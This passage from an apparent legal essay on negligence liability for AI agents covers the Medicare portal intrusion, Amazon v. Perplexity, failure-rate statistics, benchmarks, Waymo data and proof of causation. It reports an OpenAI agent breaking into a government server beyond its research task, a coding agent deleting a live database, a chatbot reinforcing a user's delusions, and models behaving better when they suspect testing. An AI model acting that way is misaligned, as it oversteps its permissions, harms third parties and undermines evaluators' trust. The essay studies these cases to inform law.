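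OpenAI could also reply that the document states an aim, not a promise that its models always achieve it. That is a reasonable answer to a claim based on a single lapse, but less so if OpenAI knew that its models often broke a particular rule and released them anyway. The document is much less useful where it relies on broad values like honesty or care, because two jurors could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model acted honestly or with care.

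As with a company's safety framework, the developer writes the rules and could weaken them. No court should accept as a defence that the published rules permitted harmful conduct. A breach of the Model Spec is therefore stronger evidence against OpenAI than compliance is in its favour.

### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. On the morning of 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the agent had run commands on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account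 or password. The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

Australian law would apply to a suit there, but suppose the portal had belonged to a hospital in California. The intrusion fits both of Ramakrishnan's triggers. A person who used a flaw in a server to run commands and read its private files would almost certainly have done so deliberately, and would probably have committed a crime. Anyone who runs a statistics website also expects a research tool to download the published tables and leave the server alone.

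The hospital would not need much help proving breach, though. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), and a jury could ask why it had open access to the internet. In the same article, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could have prevented such attacks by disconnecting the computer. The agent presumably needed some access to websites to research medical spending, but OpenAI might have limited it to a list of them.

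The hospital would have the most trouble establishing duty and damage. The agent destroyed nothing, so the hospital's loss would be the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the flaw. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court held that a former employee who sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff was not liable for trespass, because he had not damaged the company's computers or impaired how they worked. Ramakrishnan discusses an almost identical case, in which a model repeatedly enters a database and the database's owner has to spend money on security. To compensate the owner, a court would have to create a new duty of care, borrowing from the federal law against hacking.

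The other tests give mixed results. Product liability would probably not apply, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the agent. Vicarious liability fits better here than in the party-supplies example, since the agent broke in while doing the research it was assigned. Under Yao's standard, OpenAI would get some credit for its records, which let it identify the intrusion during a later review of billions of agent runs. But OpenAI did not document the incident internally until August and first emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, so the records did not help stop the agent at the time.

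A court using the Model Spec as a standard would have to ask whether it applied to an internal research agent at all. OpenAI told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". That statement would help OpenAI against an accusation of deliberate hacking, but in a negligence suit it would be close to an admission that the models malfunctioned.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

American courts have ruled on an AI agent's access to a website in a less alarming case. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and a similar California law, complaining that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026, a federal trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. According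 to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside on 4 August. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had intentionally "accessed" Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant is a tool and that only a person can break this law. The customer was therefore the person who accessed Amazon's website.

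The court relied on how the software works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the customer's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that no appeals court had faced the question before and that the ruling is tied to these facts. In September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case has gone back to the trial court. Amazon can still use its contracts with customers to set rules for using its website.

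The court interpreted one word in a statute and looked at which computer had contacted which, so it didn't need a theory of what an AI agent is. But its answer leaves a gap when an agent does something that nobody asked for. If a customer told the Assistant to find a cheap kettle and it stole other shoppers' addresses, the customer would not have meant to break in, and Perplexity could say that it had accessed nothing. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI both assigned the task and ran the agent, so it would have more trouble denying that it had accessed the portal, but it would deny that it had done so intentionally. Ramakrishnan's new duty would cover both cases, because the plaintiff would need to prove only that the developer had been careless.

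The dispute also shows a limit of comparing agents with humans. If Amazon's customers had given their passwords to human shopping assistants, lawyers could still argue about whether those assistants were trespassing. The trial judge thought Amazon's refusal mattered more than the customers' permission, and the Ninth Circuit did not need to settle the point. When the law is that unsettled for people, it would be unfair to treat an agent's conduct as a plain malfunction.

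### Intent, lawful harm and vague instructions

Many crimes and intentional torts depend on a state of mind, and critics object that software has none. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that agents are "a poor fit" for hacking offences because they cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove what the company intended or knew, which would be very difficult if nobody had foreseen what the agent did. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI systems and that legislators may have to amend the law.

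This is a serious objection to prosecuting anyone over the Medicare incident. It has less force in an injury suit, because under the malfunction rule the agent's conduct is only evidence about the developer. A court still needs to tell fraud from error, but it can often do so by looking at the information the agent had. Suppose an agent selling a used car tells a buyer that the brakes are new. If the log shows that it had just read an inspection report describing them as worn out, its conduct looks like fraud. If the report wrongly said that the brakes were new, the agent made an honest mistake. Courts already judge people's intentions mostly from what they knew and did. The difficult cases are those in which the agent had no information and made something up, since a human who did that might be lying, reckless or merely confused.

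A second objection is that agents can do great harm without doing anything that would be illegal for a human. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives the example of large numbers of agents learning to get around the safeguards against market manipulation. A simpler example is ChatGPT, which Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate and his mother's both blame for reinforcing his delusions. Ramakrishnan thinks that either trigger would cover a model that did this. The comparison with crime seems less likely to cover it, because a friend who foolishly agreed with Soelberg's suspicions would probably not have committed a crime or an intentional tort. The second trigger fits better, because most people would expect a chatbot not to tell a man with psychosis that his mother is plotting against him. Where people have no settled expectations, as with the trading agents, the plaintiff would have to prove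 negligence in the usual way.

The third objection is that users give vague instructions, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent went wrong. Heyneman's agent arguably did its job, since a sponsorship is one way into Davos. But human assistants also receive vague instructions, and a sensible one would ask before committing an employer to $31,000. In general, the more costly and irreversible a step is, the less readily a court should infer permission for it from a vague request.

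An AI agent can also do wrong by following clear instructions. If a user orders an agent to hack a competitor and it obeys at once, the user is plainly to blame, but the developer should also have to explain why the agent didn't refuse. If the user spent three weeks finding a way around its safeguards, the agent's obedience is much weaker evidence that the developer was careless, and a judge might reasonably require the plaintiff to show which precaution was missing.

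## Error rates and comparisons as legal thresholds

A live database deletion by a coding agent is weak evidence that its developer was careless if the agent does this once in ten million tasks, but strong evidence if it does so once in fifty. Developers and outsiders with access to the model can measure such rates. Measurement may not be enough for a court, though. In the gerrymandering case *Rucho*, experts measured North Carolina's map very well, and the plaintiffs still lost because the majority found no legal norm for judging the result.

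### Measuring a failure rate

Suppose the car-rental firm in the PocketOS case wants to show that the agent was too ready to delete live data. Its expert would work through six steps:

1. Define the task and the failure. The task might be fixing a login problem in a test copy of a company's software, and a failure might be any irreversible deletion that nobody asked for.
2. Collect a sample of cases that resemble the work customers really give the agent.
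3. Run the agent on each case many times, because the same model does not always act the same way on the same task.
4. Count the failures, using a rule written down beforehand.
5. Choose a baseline, such as a human engineer or a rival agent.
6. Set a threshold for treating the agent as defective or its developer as careless.

Experts can argue about the first four steps and be cross-examined on them. Courts cannot settle the last two with statistics, because those steps depend on what the law is meant to protect.

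The repeated runs closely resemble the ensembles of computer-drawn maps in *Rucho*, but unusual results have opposite implications in the two methods. A map more partisan than 3,000 neutral ones is suspicious because it is so unusual. If an agent deletes the database in one run out of 3,000, its developer may just have been unlucky. If it does so in 2,000, the deletion was typical of the agent, and the developer should have noticed.

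The computer drew its maps without partisan aims, so the ensemble itself served as a baseline. Rerunning an agent, however, shows only what that agent tends to do. For a baseline, the expert needs runs of something else, such as the same model with a confirmation step added.

An agent is also harder to reconstruct than a district map, which does not change after the legislature passes it. The expert would need the same version of Claude, the instructions that Cursor's software gave it, and a convincing copy of PocketOS's systems, including the digital key in an unrelated file. The developer may have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial.

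### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer tests its agent on 3,000 tasks and sees no harmful deletions. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

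An agent that failed once in every 1,000 tasks would still complete this test without a failure about one time in twenty. So the test shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000, and at that rate ten million tasks would produce 10,000 deletions. The agent may be far safer, but the test cannot show it. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure.

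In the earlier example of the Hand formula, a $2 million safeguard was worth buying only if errors were more common than one in 240,000 tasks. To show by testing that errors were rarer than that, a developer would need about 720,000 runs without an error.

Records of real use give much larger samples, but even they may not settle whether the safeguard is worth the money. If the agent made 50 errors in ten million real tasks, the measured rate is one in 200,000. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 150,000 to one in 270,000. The safeguard is worth the money at the higher end of that range but not at the lower end.

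The formula also assumes that the test cases are like the real ones. A developer who runs thirty scenarios a hundred times each learns a lot about those scenarios but very little about others. The PocketOS deletion required a combination of a credential problem, a stray key and a host that did not ask for confirmation, which a tester might never have thought to try.

These limits mostly hurt a developer who wants to prove that its product is safe. A plaintiff whose expert sees 40 failures in 3,000 runs can be fairly sure the true rate is between 1% and 2%. But a plaintiff suing over a very rare failure must prove carelessness, so the developer will usually benefit if nobody can measure the rate well enough.

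Road deaths show how much data rare events require. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. The robotaxi company Waymo reached that distance only in the spring of 2026, so before then even a record of no deaths would have proved little about its death rate.

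### Driverless cars and the human driver

Less severe crashes are common enough to measure, and Waymo has used them to make the best-developed comparison between an AI system and people. Waymo (2026) covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured somebody than its human benchmark predicts, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, against about 1,025 for human drivers. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Waymo's safety data page also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

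A court would want somebody other than Waymo to check these numbers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied an earlier period, from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68% reduction, compared with human drivers, in all crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. For crashes with injuries, the institute found an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure even though the years and methods differ.

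The researchers had to adjust the data to make the comparison fair. Companies with driverless cars had to report almost every scrape to the federal government, even when a car's underside touched the ground as it turned into a car park. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that injure someone. So the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included crashes in which an airbag had gone off, but not those in which somebody had complained of pain but walked away. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, only 22% qualified.

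A lawyer could challenge any of those judgements, and some must be wrong. But IIHS explains the rules, so another expert could change them and see whether Waymo still did better. The two sets of simulated maps in *Rucho* supported each other in the same way.

The average also hides large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The whole comparison is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, so allowing for chance, the true overall reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results are a poor guide to their performance on an unfamiliar mountain road.

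The human baseline in these studies also poses a legal problem because it includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Around three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver. The reasonable driver of negligence law is sober and watches the road, so a car could outperform the average human driver and still fall short of the legal standard. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so the legally correct comparison is much harder to make than Waymo's.

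For other AI systems, even the average human error rate is hard to establish. For example, there is no national register of databases that engineers have deleted by accident.

### Rival models

The institute could work out a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. Ten of the crashes it counted involved Zoox, another robotaxi company, and nobody outside Zoox could tell whether ten was a lot. A court could order Zoox to hand over its mileage. With chatbots, outsiders can usually compare error rates without a court order, by asking every model the same questions.

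Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this kind for Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model may decline to answer. The definition of its "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) leaves out every question that the model got right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

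In late 2026, leading models differed widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Results also varied with settings. Carbon scored 4% at medium effort, while in October the firm had reported 11% for it at high effort.

A plaintiff's lawyer could easily mislead a jury with the 59% figure, because it does not mean that the model gets 59% of its answers wrong. The table shows two invented models, each asked 100 questions.

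| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 12 |
| Questions declined | 4 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% |

Model X has three times the hallucination rate but gives half as many wrong answers. Something similar happens with real models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score in December and answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate.

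The right measure depends on the claim. The hallucination rate is relevant to a claim that the company should have taught its model to admit ignorance, but the share of all answers that were wrong is a better guide to whether the model was too inaccurate to sell as a reference tool.

A test of voting information came closer to measuring actual injury, because a wrong answer can keep someone from voting. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a study that the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the November midterms. Researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, put them to seven AI services and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were out of date or wrong on a stated fact,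 and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A court would care more about the second figure, because a harmless mistake doesn't give anyone a claim.

On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used Claude's developer interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary web interface.

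The objection was reasonable, though it made little difference in this case. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* (2026) explains that Claude learns from data that ends on a fixed date. Claude can therefore find a recent change to a deadline only when web search is on. Anthropic ran more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether Claude would search. A voter who used Claude's app needs the error rate for the app. If a newspaper had built its voting guide on the developer interface, the relevant rate would be the one for that interface, and the newspaper might share the blame for leaving out safeguards.

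The definition of failure matters at least as much. In September, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reported a separate test, with 400 answers from each model and questions adapted to ten states. It found flaws in 29% of the answers to its general questions in English, about twice the share in the October test. But it counted incomplete answers as flawed and asked different questions, so both figures could be correct. A judge who set the limit at 20% would have to specify which test it applied to.

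Rival models have a further weakness as a baseline. One of seven services will always come last, even if all seven are excellent, and all seven may be careless, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows. A large gap between services is still useful evidence. If ChatGPT can answer nine in ten voting questions without a factual mistake, a competitor can hardly argue that nobody could do better than two in three.

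### Earlier and safer versions

Comparing a model with the developer's previous one avoids some of these problems, since the company and the customers are usually the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI could cite this drop as a sign of care. Someone misled by the older model would answer that 92% was far too high, though the rule about later safety improvements would limit that argument.

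The comparison is most useful when a new release is worse. If an updated agent deleted files three times as often as the version it replaced, and customers could have kept using the old one, the developer would have difficulty defending the update. But a court must make sure that the test stayed the same. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November may not be comparable with the apparently better 51% in September, because Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

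This baseline also favors developers whose first agents were very unsafe. Their agents can improve every year and remain dangerous, while a developer that started with a very safe agent could lose a lawsuit over a slight decline.

A better comparison would be with the same model plus the precaution the plaintiff says was missing. An expert could run PocketOS's task 3,000 times with a confirmation step and 3,000 times without it. If the agent deleted the database in 90 runs without the step and three with it, the jury would know roughly how much the precaution reduced the risk. The result would fit easily into a design-defect claim. It would also resemble the maps in *Rucho* more closely than any other comparison would, because the expert would change only one thing.

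### A number chosen by law

Legislators and regulators can avoid the search for a baseline by setting a numerical limit. The US Food and Drug Administration can act against peanut butter that averages 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams. The number 30 doesn't follow from the idea of wholesome food, but manufacturers know the limit, and a laboratory can test whether a product meets it.

No American statute appears to set a maximum error rate for chatbots or coding agents. The closest existing model is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for judging whether a hiring test disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or ethnic group. An investigator divides the group's selection rate by the rate for the most successful group. If an employer's software selects 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is

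$$\frac{42\%}{60\%} = 0.70$$

Since 0.70 is below four-fifths (0.80), the agencies would generally treat the result as evidence of adverse impact. Anyone can do the calculation, but it can go wrong in several ways, as these invented results show.

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 0.70 (fails) | The gap could be due to chance |
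| 60,000 of 100,000 | 57,000 of 100,000 | 0.95 (passes) | Chance cannot explain the gap |
| 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 (passes) | Group B is five times as likely to be rejected |

The agencies allow for the first two problems in their guidelines. They tell investigators to be wary of small samples, and to take a smaller gap seriously if it is both statistically and practically significant. Courts treat the rule as a rough guide and often prefer tests of statistical significance.

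This crude number has lasted partly because it doesn't decide the case. Under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, an employer whose test disproportionately harms a protected group (a "disparate impact") can still win by showing that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can then point to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Utah's 2% limit for district maps had no second stage.

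Congress also wrote the norm into the statute, so judges do not have to invent a theory of fair hiring before they look at the statistics. Negligence law has a norm too, reasonable care, but it is much less definite. A legislature could borrow the structure of hiring law for AI agents by requiring developers to justify their design if their agent exceeds a certain rate of unauthorised deletions. A court would then use the rate only to decide who has to explain, so the legislature's exact choice of threshold would matter less.

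### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American suit over hiring software shows how far a plaintiff can get before producing any such number. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

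Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim but let the disparate-impact claims go forward, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed part of the decision to Workday's software, which could make the company their agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. No court appears to have decided yet whether the software disadvantages anyone, and the case does not appear to have reached trial by early December 2026.

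The four-fifths rule may be of limited help to a court at that stage. The 1978 guidelines do not cover age, although lawyers sometimes borrow the ratio for age cases. The defence to age claims is also different, because the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Measurement will also be difficult. Thousands of employers use Workday to fill different jobs, and older people may apply for different jobs than younger people do. An overall selection rate could therefore show an age gap that existed at no single employer, or hide one that existed at several. Experts would have to compare applicants for similar jobs and separate what the software recommended from what the employer did next. But courts have heard the same kind of evidence about written tests and promotion systems for decades.

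President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact claims low priority. Private plaintiffs can still bring them, so experts paid by the two sides will probably do the measuring.

### When a test stops being informative

In federal court, the judge decides whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed a method's known rate of error among the factors a judge should consider. Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes over AI standards to be largely disputes about experts. Disputes over benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, are likely to be largely about experts too.

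Benchmarks go out of date quickly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for some time the usual measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure to the problems raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so a court could not assume that an old score overstated the model's ability. A competent expert could easily explain this to the court, and a lawyer who relied on the score without one could fairly be challenged on it in cross-examination.

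When a model may have been trained on a test's questions, the remedy is to test it on new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months. A plaintiff's expert could do the same by writing new tasks after the model's release. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and when it compared 86 models in October, their net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. That is good evidence that developers had not gained much by training on the public questions.

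Scores can vary between measurements even when they are reported honestly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed several of the model's published results after its launch, including a hallucination rate, and said that most evaluations vary by a few points. If the legal limit were 50%, a model that measured 51% in one test could fall within the limit in the next. Courts can deal with this by asking for repeated measurements and a range, and by refusing to decide a case on a difference smaller than the range.

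A harder problem is that a model might behave better when it suspects it is being tested than it would at work. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in an evaluation. Volkswagen created a similar problem when it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

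An expert on AI can do something similar by comparing test results with records of real use, or by replaying real tasks so that nothing looks artificial. This should work for a coding agent that has carried out millions of jobs. For an unreleased model, or a failure that has happened only in a laboratory, the expert might have to admit that the measured rate is too low by an unknown amount. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the deception deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

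The last weakness is that a system with a good average can still act carelessly in a particular case, and better measurement cannot fix this. Suppose one of Waymo's cars runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. If the law judges the car as it would a human driver, the 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries is not a defense. Similarly, a surgeon with the best record in the state still has to pay damages for leaving a sponge inside a patient.

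The average matters more if the pedestrian claims that Waymo designed its software carelessly, because the whole fleet uses that software. Even then it would not be conclusive. A jury could accept Waymo's statistics showing that its cars are very safe and still find the company careless if it had left out a cheap fix for red lights that its engineers had been asking for. An expert can tell the jury how often the cars run red lights and what the fix would have cost. The judge decides, as a question of law, whether the jury should evaluate one drive or the design of the fleet.

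## Proof, causation and remedies

A rental firm whose bookings were deleted could persuade a judge that coding agents should ask before deleting anything, and still lose its case because it could not prove what the agent did or that asking would have saved the bookings. Plaintiffs fail this way in every area of injury law, and that does not mean the legal test is unworkable. But a sound standard would do plaintiffs little good if nearly all of them failed to prove what happened or what caused their loss.

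### Logs, versions and reruns

The best evidence in the deletion case would be a record of the agent's session: the instructions it received, the files it read, the commands it sent and the replies from Railway's server. PocketOS, Anthropic, Railway and the maker of Cursor may each hold part of that record, and the rental firm holds none of it. In federal court the firm could demand documents from the companies it sued and subpoena the others. Companies must keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. But a company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, has usually done nothing wrong.

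Judges have ordered companies to preserve AI logs. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge told the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with users' identities removed.

Logs may not exist if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone run the model. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer selling access through its own servers can log each use, but victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove that the attacker used a particular published model. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier kind of release. Negligence law offsets this a little, because a jury can find that the decision to publish was careless.

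The plaintiff's lawyers should also ask early for an order preserving the model itself, along with its settings and any hidden instructions in force that day. Even with all of these, an expert may be unable to reproduce the event. If a model deletes the database in 12 of every 1,000 attempts at a task, 50 reruns will more often than not produce no deletion. A company's lawyer could present this result as proof of innocence, but it is very weak evidence about what happened the first time.

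Developers will object that their models and test results are trade secrets. American judges rarely accept this as a reason to withhold evidence altogether. They can allow only the lawyers and experts to see it, and may require them to use a computer with no internet connection. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of DNA-matching software on similar terms, although its maker had called the code a trade secret. In an AI case, an expert may not need a copy of the model's weights, since the developer could let the expert run tests on its servers.

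### Finding an independent expert

An expert has to explain this evidence to a jury. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts also look for reliable methods when an expert relies on a technical standard. California's state courts, which are hearing most of the suits over ChatGPT, have their own rule against speculative expert testimony. An expert who ran a thousand tests and kept the results should satisfy either rule, but one who called the model deceptive after reading a single transcript might fail both.

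A plaintiff may struggle to find anyone to run the tests. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test advanced models. Some of these people probably still hold shares in those companies and have friends there. The organisations also need the developers' permission to test unreleased systems, which gives them a strong reason not to testify against the developers. Academics are freer, but the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, describes academic computer science as "captured by the industry" because companies set its research agenda.

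The shortage of experts seems a real difficulty, though it is easy to exaggerate. METR, which has former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report. But publishing a critical review is a smaller step than helping a plaintiff win damages, and METR had Anthropic's cooperation. An expert on coding agents also doesn't need special access to test a model that anyone can buy. The shortage is likely to be worst in cases about internal or unreleased models.

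Federal judges can appoint neutral experts but seldom do. In 1996 the judge overseeing thousands of claims about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not link implants to the diseases they had studied. A similar panel on chatbots and suicide could help every court hearing such a case, if the judge could find experts whom both sides trusted. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, some plaintiffs would not need an expert to prove breach, but they would still have to prove causation.

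### Whether care would have made a difference

Some scholars fear that courts won't know how to decide these claims because nobody can trace how a model reaches its output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts judge employers and car makers by their policies, training and accident rates, without explaining what happened in the brain of the employee or driver who made the mistake. This answers the concern well for breach but less completely for causation, because a plaintiff must show that the *careless* part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury.

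Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice after its developer skipped a round of safety tests. The injured user has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims.

American courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many judges presume that the user would have heeded a warning, because the user would struggle to prove it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could prove that she would have stayed well on the proper dose. The court held that if an act is negligent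 because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a sailor went overboard and the ship's captain did not turn back to search for him. The sailor had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. A search would probably have failed, but the court awarded full damages.

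The rental firm would benefit from this leniency. A jury could reasonably infer that a request for permission would have prevented the deletion, since that is the purpose of asking, even though somebody at PocketOS might have clicked "yes" without reading the question. The inference is weaker for the skipped medical tests, because nobody knows what they would have found. Courts that allow it anyway are partly letting serious carelessness make up for gaps in the evidence of cause, which may be fair to victims but makes verdicts harder to predict.

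### Criminals, suicides and supply chains

A developer can also argue that somebody else's decision was the real cause of the harm. Courts once treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but most now ask whether the risk of such a crime was the reason the defendant should have taken care. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of an apartment building. The landlord had let security lapse there, and tenants had already been assaulted and robbed. A developer that removed its model's safeguards against hacking would likewise struggle to argue that a hacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

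The defendant might have a better argument about factual cause. If another company's model would have written the same malicious code in the same few seconds, the attack would have happened anyway. The plaintiff would need evidence about what this attacker could and would have done without the defendant's model. Evidence that the attacker had tried two other models and failed would help the plaintiff much more than evidence that the attacker had never tried any others.

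Many courts used to regard suicide as the victim's own act, for which nobody else was liable unless the defendant had custody of the victim or had caused a loss of self-control. More courts now ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. A history of mental illness does not automatically defeat the claim, since a defendant can be liable for making an existing illness fatal. But the family must still show that the suicide would not have happened without the chatbot's conduct, and nobody can observe what the user would have done if the chatbot had behaved differently. The messages just before the death may therefore be more useful evidence than any statistic, especially if the user had decided to seek help and the chatbot argued against it.

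A claim can succeed even when several companies were involved, because an event can have many legal causes. If a confirmation step at either Cursor or Railway would have prevented the deletion, a jury can find both companies responsible for not including one.

Proof is difficult when only one of them was at fault and the plaintiff cannot tell which. The model might have ignored an instruction to stay in the test copy, or Cursor's software might have failed to pass the instruction on. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and a single pellet injured his eye. California's supreme court made each shooter prove that the pellet was not his. That rule applies only if both defendants were careless, so it would not help here. A complete log would settle the question, and a court might reasonably hold a missing log against the company that should have kept it.

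### From a failure rate to one deletion

Sometimes statistics are the best available evidence of cause. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 12 of 1,000 runs, and the same agent with a confirmation step does so in 2 of 1,000. The careless design then accounts for ten of the twelve deletions:

$$\frac{12-2}{12} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 83\%$$

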